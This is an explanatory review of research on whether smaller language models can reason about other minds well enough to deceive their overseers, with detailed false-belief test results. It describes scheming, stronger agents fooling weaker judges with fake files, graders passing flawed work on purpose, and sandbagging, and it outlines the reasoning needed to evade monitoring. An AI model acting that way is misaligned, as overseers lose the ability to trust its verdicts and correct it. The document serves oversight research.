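# Strategic reasoning and theory of mind in smaller language models: what the evidence shows

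## Why the strategic ability of smaller models matters for oversight

A language model is a computer program that learns to predict text by training on a very large amount of writing. Developers then train it further to answer questions, write code or carry out tasks with software tools. Its output needs to be checked, and developers give part of that work to other language models, which grade answers, flag suspicious actions or pick the better of two drafts for a model in training to imitate. A model's overseers are the people who check what it does and can correct it, along with any systems acting for them. A weaker evaluator is a model that grades the work of a more capable model.

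There are practical reasons to have a weaker model oversee a stronger one. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) starts from cases where human supervision is scarce or less capable than the system being supervised. *Trust Functions* (2026) adds that models now approach and sometimes surpass people on complex tasks, so human judgment stops being a reliable standard for them. Having a weak model oversee a strong one can therefore serve as a trial run for human oversight of more capable systems. Cost is another reason. In the experiments of *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026), a cheap check backed by an occasional expensive one was nearly as reliable as using the expensive check every time, and cost much less.

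A weaker evaluator can fail because the stronger model fools it. *FormalJudge* (2026) paired judges and agents (models that act through tools) from the Qwen 2.5 family, at 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters, in all sixteen combinations. Larger agents produced more convincing fake files and more coherent false reasoning, which swayed the judges that only read the record. Success also declined as the overseen system grew stronger, under every method, in four oversight games summarised in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. *Thinking Out Loud* (2026) reports a success rate under 52% for chains of weaker overseers at a gap of 400 points on the Elo scale, which is used to rate chess players.

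An evaluator could also see the fault and pass the work anyway. This is a failure of loyalty, so making the evaluator better at grading would not fix it. People who choose an evaluator for its limitations hope to rule out this failure.

### The capability-limit argument

*Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024) defines scheming as an AI system covertly and strategically pursuing goals that its developers did not intend. A scheming model used to grade programs might mark a thousand fairly and wrongly approve the one that matters. A model assigned to monitor the grader could also be scheming, so adding monitors helps only if overseers can trust at least one of them for a reason other than being watched by another model.

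Buck Shlegeris (2023), in *Untrusted smart models and trusted dumb models*, offered such a reason: some models are too incompetent to think deception through. The summary on the site of Redwood Research, the AI safety organisation where he works, is blunter, and speaks of an AI "too dumb to pull that off". Laid out in steps, the capability-limit argument runs:

1. To subvert its overseers on purpose, a model must be able to reason about them: that they are checking, what they will see, and how to get round it.
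2. This model does badly on tests of that reasoning.
3. A model that does badly on such tests lacks the ability.
4. So this model cannot subvert its overseers on purpose. Its verdicts may be wrong, but they are not sabotage.

Shlegeris described a test in which developers would write a multiple-choice quiz about how a disloyal AI should time its betrayal. The quiz would also include questions about the model's own circumstances, such as how much of its code a human reads before running it. Developers would train the model on part of the quiz and score it on the rest. He thought this kind of measurement was basically the only reasonable conservative method then available. It follows, as he noted, that the more capable a model is, the less confident anyone can be that it is incapable of deception. Developers therefore end up using weak models they trust to check smart models they don't.

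Balesni and colleagues give the attraction of the argument in a product of probabilities:

P(scheming causes an unacceptable outcome) = P(can scheme) × P(will scheme, if it can) × P(unacceptable outcome, if it schemes)

If the first factor is close to zero, so is the product, and there is no need to determine the model's goals. That helps considerably, because Balesni and colleagues judged the science of showing that a model has good goals too immature to support a safety argument.

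Developers have also made this kind of argument for their strongest models. Google DeepMind published one in 2025 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, arguing that the model lacked either the stealth or the situational awareness needed to cause severe harm. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) begins its misalignment case by claiming that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, but lists as a limitation that these capabilities might be stronger than the company believes. The argument looks less secure for the strongest models every year. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) presents a safety case that relies partly on inability, and says that any future version is expected to drop that part. Inability is still plausible on its face for a grader with a few billion parameters, so the claim is worth testing there.

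Some have objected to the premise that deliberate subversion requires reasoning about overseers. Balesni and colleagues point out that a malicious person or another AI system could train a model to plant vulnerabilities in code, even if the model could never have come up with the plan. A reader who replied to Shlegeris's post thought subversion required less reasoning than he did, because a model that misbehaves in a small, random share of cases needs only a rough idea of how often anyone is looking. A reply in the same discussion was that a model too weak for the quiz would be unlikely to think of scheming. Another reader observed that people often feign more loyalty to an employer than they feel, and that a model could pick up the habit by imitating their writing, without reasoning about overseers. The reply about the quiz seems right for plans that a model has to invent, but it doesn't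 address plans that someone plants or habits that a model copies, so even a sound version of the argument would not show that a model is too weak to be dangerous.

Poor test results also may not show that a model lacks an ability. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, judged that DeepMind's test results only weakly confirmed that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the relevant abilities in deployment.

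### What reasoning about an overseer would involve

Strategic reasoning means choosing actions based on what another agent believes, wants and is likely to do. To scheme, according to Balesni and colleagues, a model must be able to recognise that a party with opposing goals has influence over it through some form of oversight. It must also be able to see that it should play along for now, evade or disable the oversight, or change the other party's goals, and then carry out that choice.

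To pass a flawed program undetected, a grader must first notice that it is being monitored. Part of this is evaluation awareness, the ability to tell a test from ordinary use. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) of OpenAI, in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, use the broader term metagaming for reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the task's scenario. They found it in OpenAI's frontier models and regard it as harmless in itself but necessary for evading monitoring.

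Next, the grader has to represent what the overseer knows, such as whether the person who reads the verdict will also have run the program. This requires theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others and to predict their behaviour from them. False-belief tasks provide evidence about this ability. The grader then has to plan, which means selecting a sequence of actions for a goal before carrying it out. Here, the plan is to grade strictly where people re-check and leniently where they do not. Puzzles and long tasks measure planning, but they also measure the separate ability to complete many steps without a mistake. If the overseer changes its checks in response, the grader also needs opponent modelling, which means inferring another player's strategy or beliefs from its behaviour and using the inference to choose an action. Games are the natural way to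 test this ability.

On this account, a model that truly lacks any one of these abilities cannot scheme unaided, which supports the capability-limit argument. But a weaker evaluator could get help from the stronger model whose text it reads, because that text could contain a plan for scheming.

### The false-belief task

Wimmer and Perner (1983), in *Beliefs about beliefs*, tested theory of mind in children aged three to nine with a story about a boy named Maxi. *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn, 2026) retells a version in which Maxi and his mother put chocolate in a blue cupboard. While he is out playing, she moves it to a green one. He then comes home wanting the chocolate, and the child has to say where he will look. The right answer is the blue cupboard, because Maxi didn't see his mother move the chocolate. A child who considers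 only where the chocolate is now will point to the green one.

None of the three-to-four-year-olds pointed to the original location in both of the stories they saw, but 57% of those aged four to six did, as did 86% of those aged six to nine. The four-to-six-year-olds who answered wrongly had forgotten the original location in only about a fifth of cases, so forgetting was not the main problem. The experiment also tested deception. The character now wanted either to mislead a rival about where the object was or to tell a friend the truth. Children who had identified his belief correctly also worked out, 85% of the time, that he would send the rival to the place he thought was wrong (where the object actually was) and the friend to where he believed the object was. Children who could represent a false belief could therefore usually work out how it would affect a lie, which is a fair reason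 for people worried about deceptive machines to be interested in the test.

Later work found a similar shift, though not always at the same age. In *White matter maturation is associated with the emergence of Theory of Mind* (2017), three-year-olds averaged 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1, and four-year-olds averaged 0.65. In *Preschoolers' Development of Theory of Mind* (2018), a study of Japanese children, 4 of 28 passed at age three, 7 of 28 at four, 13 of 27 at five and 19 of 27 at six. Only the six-year-olds did better than chance. This variation is reason enough to be cautious about headlines that say a language model has the theory of mind of a child of a particular age.

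In a false-belief task, a character misses a change, and the question is where the character will look or what the character will think. In the best-known variant, from 1985, a doll named Sally puts a marble away and leaves, and another doll, Anne, moves it. The matching true-belief control tells the same story except that the character sees the change, so the correct answer matches the actual state of the world.

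To test a language model, researchers usually stop the story just before the final word ("Sally looks for the marble in the …") and compare the probabilities that the model gives to the two places. *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (Rivière, Jones and Trott, 2026) uses the log ratio of these probabilities, log₂(p(start)/p(end)). A value above zero means the model gives the original place the higher probability, which is right in a false-belief story and wrong in a true-belief control. The stories come from a set of 192 passages, with 16 versions of each of 12 plots. Human adults answered 83% of the false-belief questions correctly.

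Researchers disagree about how much passing the task shows, even in people. Kouwenhoven and colleagues report a consensus that the task captures an essential part of theory of mind, and say that performance on it correlates with real social skills such as detecting lies. Rivière and colleagues cite critics who find that it predicts other measures poorly and also draws on other abilities, and themselves treat it only as an index of sensitivity to mental states. This is the safer reading for language models, because passing both the task and its control shows only that a model's answers vary correctly with what the character saw.

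### Smaller models and their insides

Researchers usually measure a model's size by its number of parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts. A base model is trained only to predict text. An instruction-tuned model is trained further to follow instructions, and some models are also trained to write out long reasoning before they answer. The difference matters for testing because a base model may continue a question with another question, while the instruction-tuned version answers it.

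With an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, researchers can also examine the activations, the intermediate numbers the model computes as it reads. They can train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict something from the activations, such as whether a character in a story holds a false belief. A successful probe shows that the activations contain this information, but not whether the model uses it. Steering helps test whether it does. Researchers add a direction to the activations and check whether the output changes.

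As of December 2026, "smaller" means well below the frontier in size, and in the experiments discussed here it mostly means open-weight models of about 0.3 to 70 billion parameters. Some open-weight models are far larger than that, and the second update of the International AI Safety Report (2025) put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones. Size is also an unreliable guide to ability across generations. In games against other players, gemma-4-31b (31 billion parameters) ranked above the older llama-3.3-70b (70 billion). A poor score from a 7-billion-parameter model of 2023 is therefore weak evidence about a model of the same size today.

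### Three readings of a test score

A model that fails a false-belief task may lack the ability, or it may have the ability but not show it because of the task's wording or because something in the situation called for a worse answer. *Large language models are able to downplay their cognitive abilities* (2024) tests models on the Maxi story while they play the part of a child, and reports that models can perform below their ability in order to fit such a role. Balesni and colleagues worry about sandbagging, a less innocent case in which a model underperforms on purpose. Elicitation uses prompting or training to make a model show an ability it may have, and is meant to narrow the gap between what a model can do and what it shows.

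A pass can also mislead, because the model may have relied on a surface feature that gives the right answer without the reasoning the test is meant to measure. Kouwenhoven and colleagues found that the word "thinks" may be one such feature, since it pushes models towards the answer that is right in false-belief stories but wrong in their controls.

These mistakes differ in seriousness for an overseer. Crediting a model with an ability when it only followed a cue leads to unnecessary distrust, but missing an ability it has means trusting a grader because of a false belief about what it can do.

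Different kinds of evidence on smaller models help answer different questions. Comparing false-belief scores across model sizes and stages of training shows when models begin to answer correctly, and altered stories with matched controls test whether a cue produces those answers. Researchers use probes and steering to look for beliefs represented inside the model. Training experiments can bring out an ability that ordinary prompting missed, or create a new one. Planning tasks and games require a model to act on its reasoning, and tests of evaluation awareness measure whether it recognizes that it is being evaluated.

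## False-belief scores across model sizes and over the course of training

In *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models* (2023), Kosinski gave 40 false-belief tasks to successive versions of GPT-3, an OpenAI model with about 175 billion parameters. The May 2020 version solved about 40% of them and the January 2022 version solved 70%, which he compared with the performance of children aged three and a half and six, respectively. But a model could get scores like these by always answering as if the character were wrong, and after comments from reviewers Kosinski reworked the test. In the revised paper, *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2023), each task consists of a false-belief story, three true-belief controls, and versions of all four with the two places or objects swapped. Half of the tasks involve a moved object, and the rest involve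 a mislabeled container, such as a bag of popcorn marked "chocolate" that the character has not opened.

To solve a task, a model had to correctly answer two questions about each of its eight stories, one about the facts and one about the character's belief. The November 2022 version of GPT-3 dropped from 90% on the original test to 20% on this one. GPT-4 dropped less, from 95% to 75%, which is about the level of six-year-olds. Models with 6.7 billion parameters or fewer solved none of the tasks.

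A model could get a score of zero here while answering most of the questions correctly. If it got each question right 75% of the time, with its errors falling at random, it would solve only about 1% of the tasks (0.75¹⁶), and so probably none of the 40. Kosinski warned that no set of failures can prove that a model lacks theory of mind.

Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024), in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, ran a wider set of tests on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and LLaMA2-70B, an open-weight model with 70 billion parameters. All three models scored at ceiling on the false-belief task, as did people, and the models did nearly as well on newly written stories with the same logic. LLaMA2-70B scored below people on irony, hints and stories in which characters say things they don't mean. It beat people only at recognising a faux pas. In one faux pas story, Lisa calls her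 friend's curtains horrible, and the question is whether she knew they were new. The right answer to such questions is always no. Follow-up tests suggested that LLaMA2-70B tended to say that characters didn't know things. GPT-4 did badly because it would not give a definite answer, but it was right every time when asked which answer was more likely, so the original faux pas scores had ranked the two models in the wrong order.

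Street, Siy and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks*, tested longer chains of mental states. They count "I think you believe" as second order, and their true-or-false statements about seven short stories go up to sixth order. They queried five models in 2023 and early 2024. LaMDA (35 billion parameters) answered "true" to everything, so it scored 50%. GPT-3.5 (175 billion) scored 52%, PaLM (540 billion) 59%, Flan-PaLM (also 540 billion) 84% and GPT-4 89%. People scored 90%, but this score is based on the majority answer to each statement, which hides individual mistakes.

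Flan-PaLM is PaLM with instruction tuning, so size cannot explain the 25-point gap between them. Street and colleagues suggest that a model needs to be large to have the potential for this kind of reasoning, and needs further training to realise it. PaLM's low score is also weak evidence about theory of mind in particular, because the model got only 60% of the plain factual statements right and answered "true" much more often when the question offered "true or false" than when it offered "false or true".

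Researchers still disagree about why the scores are high. Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, think the sudden jump in newer models probably means that developers trained them for such tasks. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) raises the possibility that GPT-4 had memorised the published tests. Kosinski used new stories, as did Strachan and colleagues, which makes memorised wording unlikely, but a model could still have learned the general plot. Street and colleagues, citing *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025), add that researchers have not agreed whether a model must only match human answers or must also reach them by similar computations. For an overseer the answers matter more, because a model that predicts people's beliefs by different computations can still act on the predictions.

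Most of this early evidence came from a few closed models whose size and training data are not public. Since then, researchers have run the same test on dozens of open-weight models and on copies of those models saved during training. Larger models generally score higher, but with large exceptions, and the amount of training text also matters.

### How the 192-passage test works

Sean Trott and others wrote the 192 passages for a study published in 2023. The 16 versions of each plot differ in four ways: whether the character sees the object move, which place the text mentions first, which it mentions last, and whether the final sentence describes what the character thinks or does. Half of the passages are false-belief stories and half are true-belief controls.

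In one plot, David stores some wine in the garage and takes a drink from the fridge. He goes out for snacks, and while he is gone Marta moves the wine to the fridge. David comes home wanting the wine, and the passage breaks off at "David goes to get the wine from the". Suppose a model gives "garage" a probability of 0.32 and "fridge" a probability of 0.08, with the rest spread over other words. The model's score, the log ratio of the two, is:

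log₂(0.32) − log₂(0.08) = log₂(4) = 2

The score is positive, so the model favours the garage, which is correct.

In the control, David watches Marta move the wine before he goes out. Suppose the model now gives "garage" 0.20 and "fridge" 0.10. The score is log₂(2) = 1, down from 2. This is a change in the right direction, but the score is still positive, so the model gets the control wrong. If such changes recur reliably across the passages, the model is sensitive to what the character knows, even though its accuracy on this pair is 50%. A model that always picked the starting place would also be right 50% of the time, without any such sensitivity.

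The human figures come from the same 2023 study, which Jones, Trott and Bergen (2024) describe in detail in *Comparing Humans and Large Language Models on an Experimental Protocol Inventory*. Each of 1,156 people recruited online read one passage and then, on a new page, completed the last sentence with a single word. The researchers excluded 513 people who misremembered where the object had been at the start or the end, and a few more for other reasons, which left 613. The human score of about 83% therefore includes only people who remembered both locations correctly. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that such exclusions can inflate the score, and no one applied a similar filter to the models.

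### Results for 41 open-weight models

Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, tested 41 models on the passages. The models came from five families (Gemma 2, Llama 3, OLMo 2, Pythia and Qwen 2.5), which are groups of models from one developer that share much of their design and training. The largest models in this main sample had about 32 billion parameters.

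Trott and colleagues tested whether what the character had seen helped predict each model's scores, after controlling for the final verb, the order of the places and differences between plots. It did so reliably in 14 of the 41 models (34%), always in the right direction. The other 27 may also be sensitive to what characters know. The study had only 12 plots and used a stricter significance threshold to account for running 41 tests, so it could easily have missed a weak effect in individual models. An analysis of all the models together did find the effect.

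Versions of OLMo 2 13B (13 billion parameters) had the best accuracy, at 74.5%, compared with a mean of 56.4% across models and 82.7% for people. Guessing would give 50%, so the average model covered about a fifth of the distance from chance to human performance, and the best covered about three quarters. What the character had seen also affected people's answers in a way that no model's probabilities could fully account for. Larger models better matched how people's answers varied from passage to passage, but the closest match, an instruction-tuned OLMo 2 13B, explained only 26% of that variance.

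A tenfold increase in parameters was associated with a gain of about 8 percentage points in accuracy. Neither the amount of training text nor instruction tuning had a reliable independent effect in this analysis. On the parameter trend, a model with 70 billion parameters should beat one with 13 billion by about six points. In an appendix, Trott and colleagues report results for seven larger models: four versions of Llama 3 and 3.1 70B, Qwen 2.5 72B, and two versions of Mixtral 8x7B, which combines eight smaller expert networks. All seven were sensitive to what the character knew, but their accuracy ranged from 57.8% to 73.4%, so none beat the best 13-billion-parameter model.

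Completing a sentence may be an unnatural task for a model trained to answer questions, so in a second appendix Trott and colleagues gave 21 instruction-tuned models the same passages with a direct question, such as where David thinks the wine is. Average accuracy rose from 59.4% to 62%, but the best models did not improve. The difference in format therefore explains little of the gap between models and people. In both formats, though, the researchers scored only the next word, so the models could not write out any reasoning first.

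Jones and colleagues had earlier tested GPT-3 models of several sizes on the passages. The table shows their results next to some of those from Trott and colleagues. The GPT-3 model sizes are estimates from outside OpenAI.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Correct | Tested by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3 ada | 0.35 | 51% | Jones and colleagues |
| GPT-3 babbage | 1.3 | 46% | Jones and colleagues |
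| GPT-3 curie | 6.7 | 48% | Jones and colleagues |
| GPT-3 davinci | 175 | 61% | Jones and colleagues |
| GPT-3 text-davinci-002, instruction-tuned | 175 | 74% | Jones and colleagues |
| OLMo 2 13B | 13 | 74.5% | Trott and colleagues |
| Mixtral 8x7B, instruction-tuned | 8 × 7 | 57.8% | Trott and colleagues |
| Llama 3 70B, instruction-tuned | 70 | 73.4% | Trott and colleagues |

OLMo 2 13B, from late 2024, matched the best GPT-3 result with less than a tenth of the parameters. The three smaller models in the GPT-3 series scored at chance, which in 2022 could reasonably have suggested that the task needed well over 6.7 billion parameters. Any claim that models below a certain size cannot do this task should therefore include the date of the models tested.

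Other work on the same passages supports the general trend but not the exact ranking. Kouwenhoven and colleagues tested 17 open-weight models, from 270 million to 70 billion parameters, including newer families such as Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and OLMo 3. Larger models were again more often right overall, but the gain came from the false-belief stories, and scores on the true-belief controls fell. For OLMo 2 at the end of pretraining, the first stage in which a model learns to predict text, averaging their four conditions gives 52% at 1 billion parameters, 57% at 7 billion, 64% at 13 billion and 73% at 32 billion. Trott and colleagues found that the 13-billion-parameter model scored higher than the 32-billion one. The two groups calculated word probabilities slightly differently and may have used different saved copies of the models, and such differences are apparently enough to change the order of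 two neighbouring sizes.

Kouwenhoven and colleagues also checked whether some of these models could have memorised the test passages. The developers of OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 publish their training data, so the team searched the likely sources and found web links to the test but not the passages themselves. Outsiders can't run the same check on GPT-4 because its training data isn't public.

### When the ability appears in training

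The developers of OLMo 2 and Pythia have released checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at intervals during training. Rivière and colleagues ran the 192 passages on checkpoints from three OLMo 2 models (1 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters) and four Pythia models (14 million, 1 billion, 6.9 billion and 12 billion). The largest models they tested from the two suites are almost the same size, but OLMo 2 13B had processed 5 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) by the end of its main training stage, about 17 times as many as the 299 billion Pythia 12B had processed.

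The Pythia models stayed at chance at every size. So did the smallest OLMo 2 model, despite being trained on 4 trillion tokens. Only the OLMo 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters improved, towards the end of the main stage of training. Scores rose only when a model was both large enough and trained on enough text.

Comparing the two suites doesn't isolate one cause, because OLMo 2 and Pythia also differ in design and in the kind of text they were trained on. The checkpoints of OLMo 2 13B are better evidence, because they all have the same design and number of parameters, and the late ones succeed on tasks that the early ones fail.

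For most of training, the models tended to answer with the object's actual location. Averaged over all its checkpoints, OLMo 2 13B got 64% of the true-belief passages right but only 49% of the false-belief ones, and every other model showed the same bias. Children who fail the Maxi task make a similar mistake by pointing to where the chocolate is now.

Kouwenhoven and colleagues compared this slow progress with the learning of grammar. OLMo 2 passed 80% on a grammar test after seeing 0.05% of its training text, but rose above chance on the false-belief task only after seeing 12.5%. Its false-belief scores then fluctuated between checkpoints, while its grammar scores stayed steady. The 7-billion-parameter model needed at least 300 billion tokens to score stably above chance. Pythia's training ended at 299 billion, so the larger Pythia models may have failed because their training stopped too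 early. In that case, a test of Pythia 12B alone would understate what a model of that size can learn.

Further training on example answers and preferred responses, after the main stage, markedly improved OLMo 2 13B's results on false-belief passages that end with an action, such as David going to get the wine. Rivière and colleagues regard these passages as the best test of reasoning about minds, because the last sentence doesn't mention a belief. It is less certain how far this improvement holds for other models. Kouwenhoven and colleagues found an overall benefit from instruction tuning, while Trott and colleagues, who tested more models but older ones, found no reliable benefit.

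### A character who always knows the truth

Rivière and colleagues then changed the last sentence of each passage to be about the other character. In the wine story this is Marta, who moved the wine herself, so she knows it is in the fridge regardless of what David saw.

OLMo 2 13B, the best performer of the seven, got this wrong. It gave the garage the higher probability when the sentence began "Marta thinks", and only the 14-million-parameter Pythia model made the same error. OLMo 2 13B also favoured the garage for Marta when David was the one with a false belief, as if she shared it.

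To test whether the model had simply lost track of the story, Rivière and colleagues asked it four factual questions about each passage, 768 in all. It learned to identify the object's starting and final locations earlier than it learned the false-belief task, and with greater accuracy. One would expect this order if beliefs build on facts. The model could also identify who had moved the object, but when asked who had put it in its original location, it tended to name the character who moved it later. This bias remained even when the questions were reworded to be almost identical.

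The model could often predict that David would look in the garage but couldn't reliably state that he had put the wine there. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that it inferred David's belief from what he had done and seen. Rivière and colleagues suggest that the model may have a collection of overlapping sensitivities instead of a single ability to reason about minds.

This is more relevant to the capability-limit argument than overall accuracy is, because a grader that carried one person's ignorance over to another would often misjudge which of its overseers it could fool. However, the evidence comes from a single model, which Rivière and colleagues tested at the end of its main pretraining stage, without the instruction tuning that a grader would normally have had.

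### Limits of comparing models by size

The average trend is a poor guide to a particular model, because parameters, training text and instruction tuning together explained only 44% of the differences in accuracy in the analysis by Trott and colleagues. The 41 models are also not fully independent cases. Models from the same family gave similar patterns of answers, so the trend partly reflects differences between five developers' methods. Trott and colleagues limit their claims to the models they tested.

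The range of sizes is narrow too. Nearly all of the evidence from open-weight models concerns models with 32 billion parameters or fewer, with a handful around 70 billion, so it cannot show whether accuracy on these passages levels off or keeps rising at larger sizes. The models are also old by the standards of December 2026. Trott and colleagues used Pythia, which dates from 2023, and other models mostly from 2024. The newest families that Kouwenhoven and colleagues tested came out in 2025.

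A model's false-belief score may depend as much on the test as on the model. LLaMA2-70B scored at ceiling when Strachan and colleagues let it answer false-belief questions in its own words. Its successor, Llama 3 70B, scored at most 73.4% on the 192 passages. That test compared the probabilities of two words, and half of its stories were true-belief controls. The newer model was probably not worse at following who knew what. Either the controls exposed a weakness that the easier test had missed, or the scoring method understated the newer model's ability.

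## Altered stories and matched controls: ability or shallow cues

In most false-belief stories, the right answer is the place where the object started or the word on a misleading label. A model could learn to rely on a shallow cue, giving that answer to any story that looks like the usual one without tracking what the character knows. To check for this, researchers change a detail so that the other answer becomes correct, and see whether the model's answer changes too.

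### Small changes that reverse the right answer

*Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (Ullman, 2023) altered two stories that GPT-3.5 had passed in Kosinski's original study, each in four ways. In one story, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". She reads the label but can't see inside. GPT-3.5 correctly completed "She believes that the bag is full of" with "chocolate", at a probability of 99%. When Ullman made the bag transparent, so that Sam could see the popcorn, GPT-3.5 still gave "chocolate" a probability of 95%.

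GPT-3.5 did no better when Sam could not read (98%), when a friend she believed had told her the bag held popcorn (97%), or when she had filled the bag and written the label herself (87%). In the other story, John puts a cat in a basket, and Mark moves it to a box while John is out. GPT-3.5 still expected John to think the cat was where he had left it when both containers were see-through, when the cat was sitting on top of them in plain view, or when Mark had phoned to tell him about the move. When asked about Mark, it gave the basket a 99% probability, although Mark had taken the cat out of it. OLMo 2 13B made the same mistake about Marta and the wine.

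Ullman argued that failures like these should outweigh a good average score. If a machine answers a hundred questions like 5 × 5 correctly but fails completely on 213 × 261, it has probably memorised answers instead of learning a method, so nobody should conclude that it has mastered 99% of multiplication. He also thought researchers should start from a strong presumption that a language model has no theory of mind, since people are quick to see minds where there are none.

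His own evidence came from eight handwritten stories and one model, and some of the answers were sensitive to small changes in the prompt. When the transparent-bag story ended with "She loves eating" instead, GPT-3.5 rated popcorn more likely, by 58% to 36%. An earlier version of the paper had reported the opposite, apparently because of an extra space in the prompt.

Shapira, Levy and colleagues (2023), in *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*, ran a larger test. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up hints from his owner.) They applied Ullman's alterations to Kosinski's stories, producing 183 questions about 40 stories. GPT-4 answered 97.5% of the belief questions correctly in the original moved-object stories. It answered none correctly when the containers were transparent or when the object was on the containers instead of in them.

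An older model, text-davinci-002, scored 67% and 71% on those two alterations. On questions about the other character, it scored 94% and GPT-4 scored 69%. GPT-4 was therefore better at the usual story but worse at several variations, as one would expect if it had learned the usual plot more thoroughly.

Shapira and colleagues offered two other explanations for wrong answers, either of which could apply to a model that can follow beliefs. People seldom write down the obvious, so they are unlikely to write a story in which someone sees an object and believes what they see. Training newer models to be helpful may also lead them to treat every detail of a prompt as important, including a label that the character can't read. Correct answers are just as hard to interpret. Most of the models did well on true-belief controls for the mislabelled containers, but the correct contents were usually mentioned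 last, so a model could have passed by repeating them.

The study gave the altered stories only to GPT models. It gave the smaller of its 15 models other tests, with mixed results. Flan-T5-XXL (11 billion parameters), for example, scored 96% on 100 questions about the social behaviour of moving shapes.

### A search for stories that models get wrong

Sclar, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Explore Theory-of-Mind*, automated the search for stories that models get wrong. Their program, ExploreToM, builds stories out of simple actions, such as entering a room, moving an object or telling someone a fact. After each action it updates a record of what every character knows. In some stories, a character watches in secret or gets distracted without the others noticing. The program adds a few actions at a time, tests the target model on the story so far, and favours the continuations that the model gets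 wrong. The correct answers come from the record, and a human check of 100 questions confirmed 99% of the answers.

The headline accuracies, 0% for Llama 3.1 70B and 9% for GPT-4o, are each model's worst scores across 18 kinds of story, and the program had picked the stories because that model failed them. On the kind each model handled best, Llama scored 75% and GPT-4o 77%. On a random sample of questions about the stories picked to be hard for each model, Llama scored 57% and GPT-4o 61%. Because all these stories were chosen for their difficulty, none of the figures estimates how often the models would go wrong on an ordinary story.

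The breakdown by type of question is more useful. About half of the questions had the same answer whichever character they were about, so a model could answer them from the facts of the story without separating one character's knowledge from another's. The models did worse on these than on the questions where the characters differed:

| Model | Characters differ | Characters agree |
| --- | --- | --- |
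| Llama 3.1 70B | 49% | 31% |
| GPT-4o | 58% | 37% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 45% | 26% |

Many of the failures therefore came from losing track of events. A model that loses track of where things are will also give wrong answers about beliefs, even if it can reason about beliefs when it has the facts right. ExploreToM searched for stories with low scores of any kind, so it may have found an unusual number with confusing events. Even so, a very low score on this test is poor evidence of a specific inability to understand other minds.

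### Which step fails

Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, tested which inferences models were missing in the transparent-container story. In their example, Anna finds a transparent container of ice cream labelled "jam". She reads the label and is delighted, and the model has to say which of the two she loves eating. To reach the right answer, ice cream, the model has to infer that Anna can see through the container, that she looks at it when she reads the label, that she recognises what is inside, and that this is what delights her. Pi and colleagues wrote versions of the story that stated one or more of these steps, and tried each version on 14 scenarios, 20 times per scenario.

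| Version of the story | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The container is "transparent" | 22% | 20% |
| The container is "see-through" | 19% | 20% |
| Anyone can see inside it | 19% | 20% |
| She reads the label, then looks at the container | 37% | 40% |
| She looks and recognises what is inside | 54% | 90% |
| She looks and visualises what is inside | not tested | 56% |
| She looks and recognises what the label says | not tested | 27% |

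Explaining what "transparent" means made no difference. Stating that Anna looked at the container helped, but both models still scored below the 50% expected from guessing. GPT-4 improved greatly only when the story stated that she recognised the contents. Pi and colleagues added the last two versions to rule out simpler explanations, such as the extra distance from the word on the label or the mere mention of something mental, and neither version brought scores close to 90%. GPT-3.5 was barely above chance even with the missing step supplied, so it must have had other problems.

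GPT-4 had missed that a person who looks at something generally knows what it is. Whether this was a failure to reason about beliefs depends on whether that inference counts as part of such reasoning. GPT-4 could usually draw the right conclusion when the story said that Anna recognised the contents, although this left little to work out. Pi and colleagues consider the missed inference arguably a crucial part of theory of mind. They concluded that the models were doing more than matching patterns but were less robust than people.

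This gap would be important for a grader, because what an overseer knows depends largely on which files and logs they have looked at. But the result comes from two closed models from 2023, and adding one sentence removed most of the gap for the stronger model.

### The effect of the word "thinks"

The 192-passage test includes matched controls. Half of the false-belief passages and half of the controls end with a belief ("David thinks the wine is in the"), and the rest end with an action ("David goes to get the wine from the"). This gives four groups of 48.

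A rule could ignore the story and use only the ending, answering with the starting place after "thinks" and the final place otherwise. It would score 100% on false-belief passages with "thinks" but 0% on those with an action, because David would look in the starting place and the rule gives the final one. In the true-belief controls, these scores would be reversed. Over the whole set, the rule would get 96 of 192 passages right, or 50%. A researcher who used only false-belief passages ending in "thinks" would see a perfect score and mistake it for theory of mind.

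Kouwenhoven and colleagues found that real models tend to follow this rule. Across the 17 models they tested, the word "thinks" improved accuracy on false-belief passages and reduced it on the controls. The table compares the rule with the four sizes of OLMo 2 at the end of pretraining.

| Passages | Rule | 1B | 7B | 13B | 32B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| False belief, "thinks" | 100% | 29% | 56% | 94% | 98% |
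| False belief, action | 0% | 25% | 4% | 54% | 83% |
| True belief, "thinks" | 0% | 75% | 69% | 19% | 35% |
| True belief, action | 100% | 77% | 100% | 90% | 75% |
| All passages | 50% | 52% | 57% | 64% | 73% |

At this stage OLMo 2 13B is biased towards the object's starting location. Rivière and colleagues found a bias towards its actual location, but they averaged over the whole of training.

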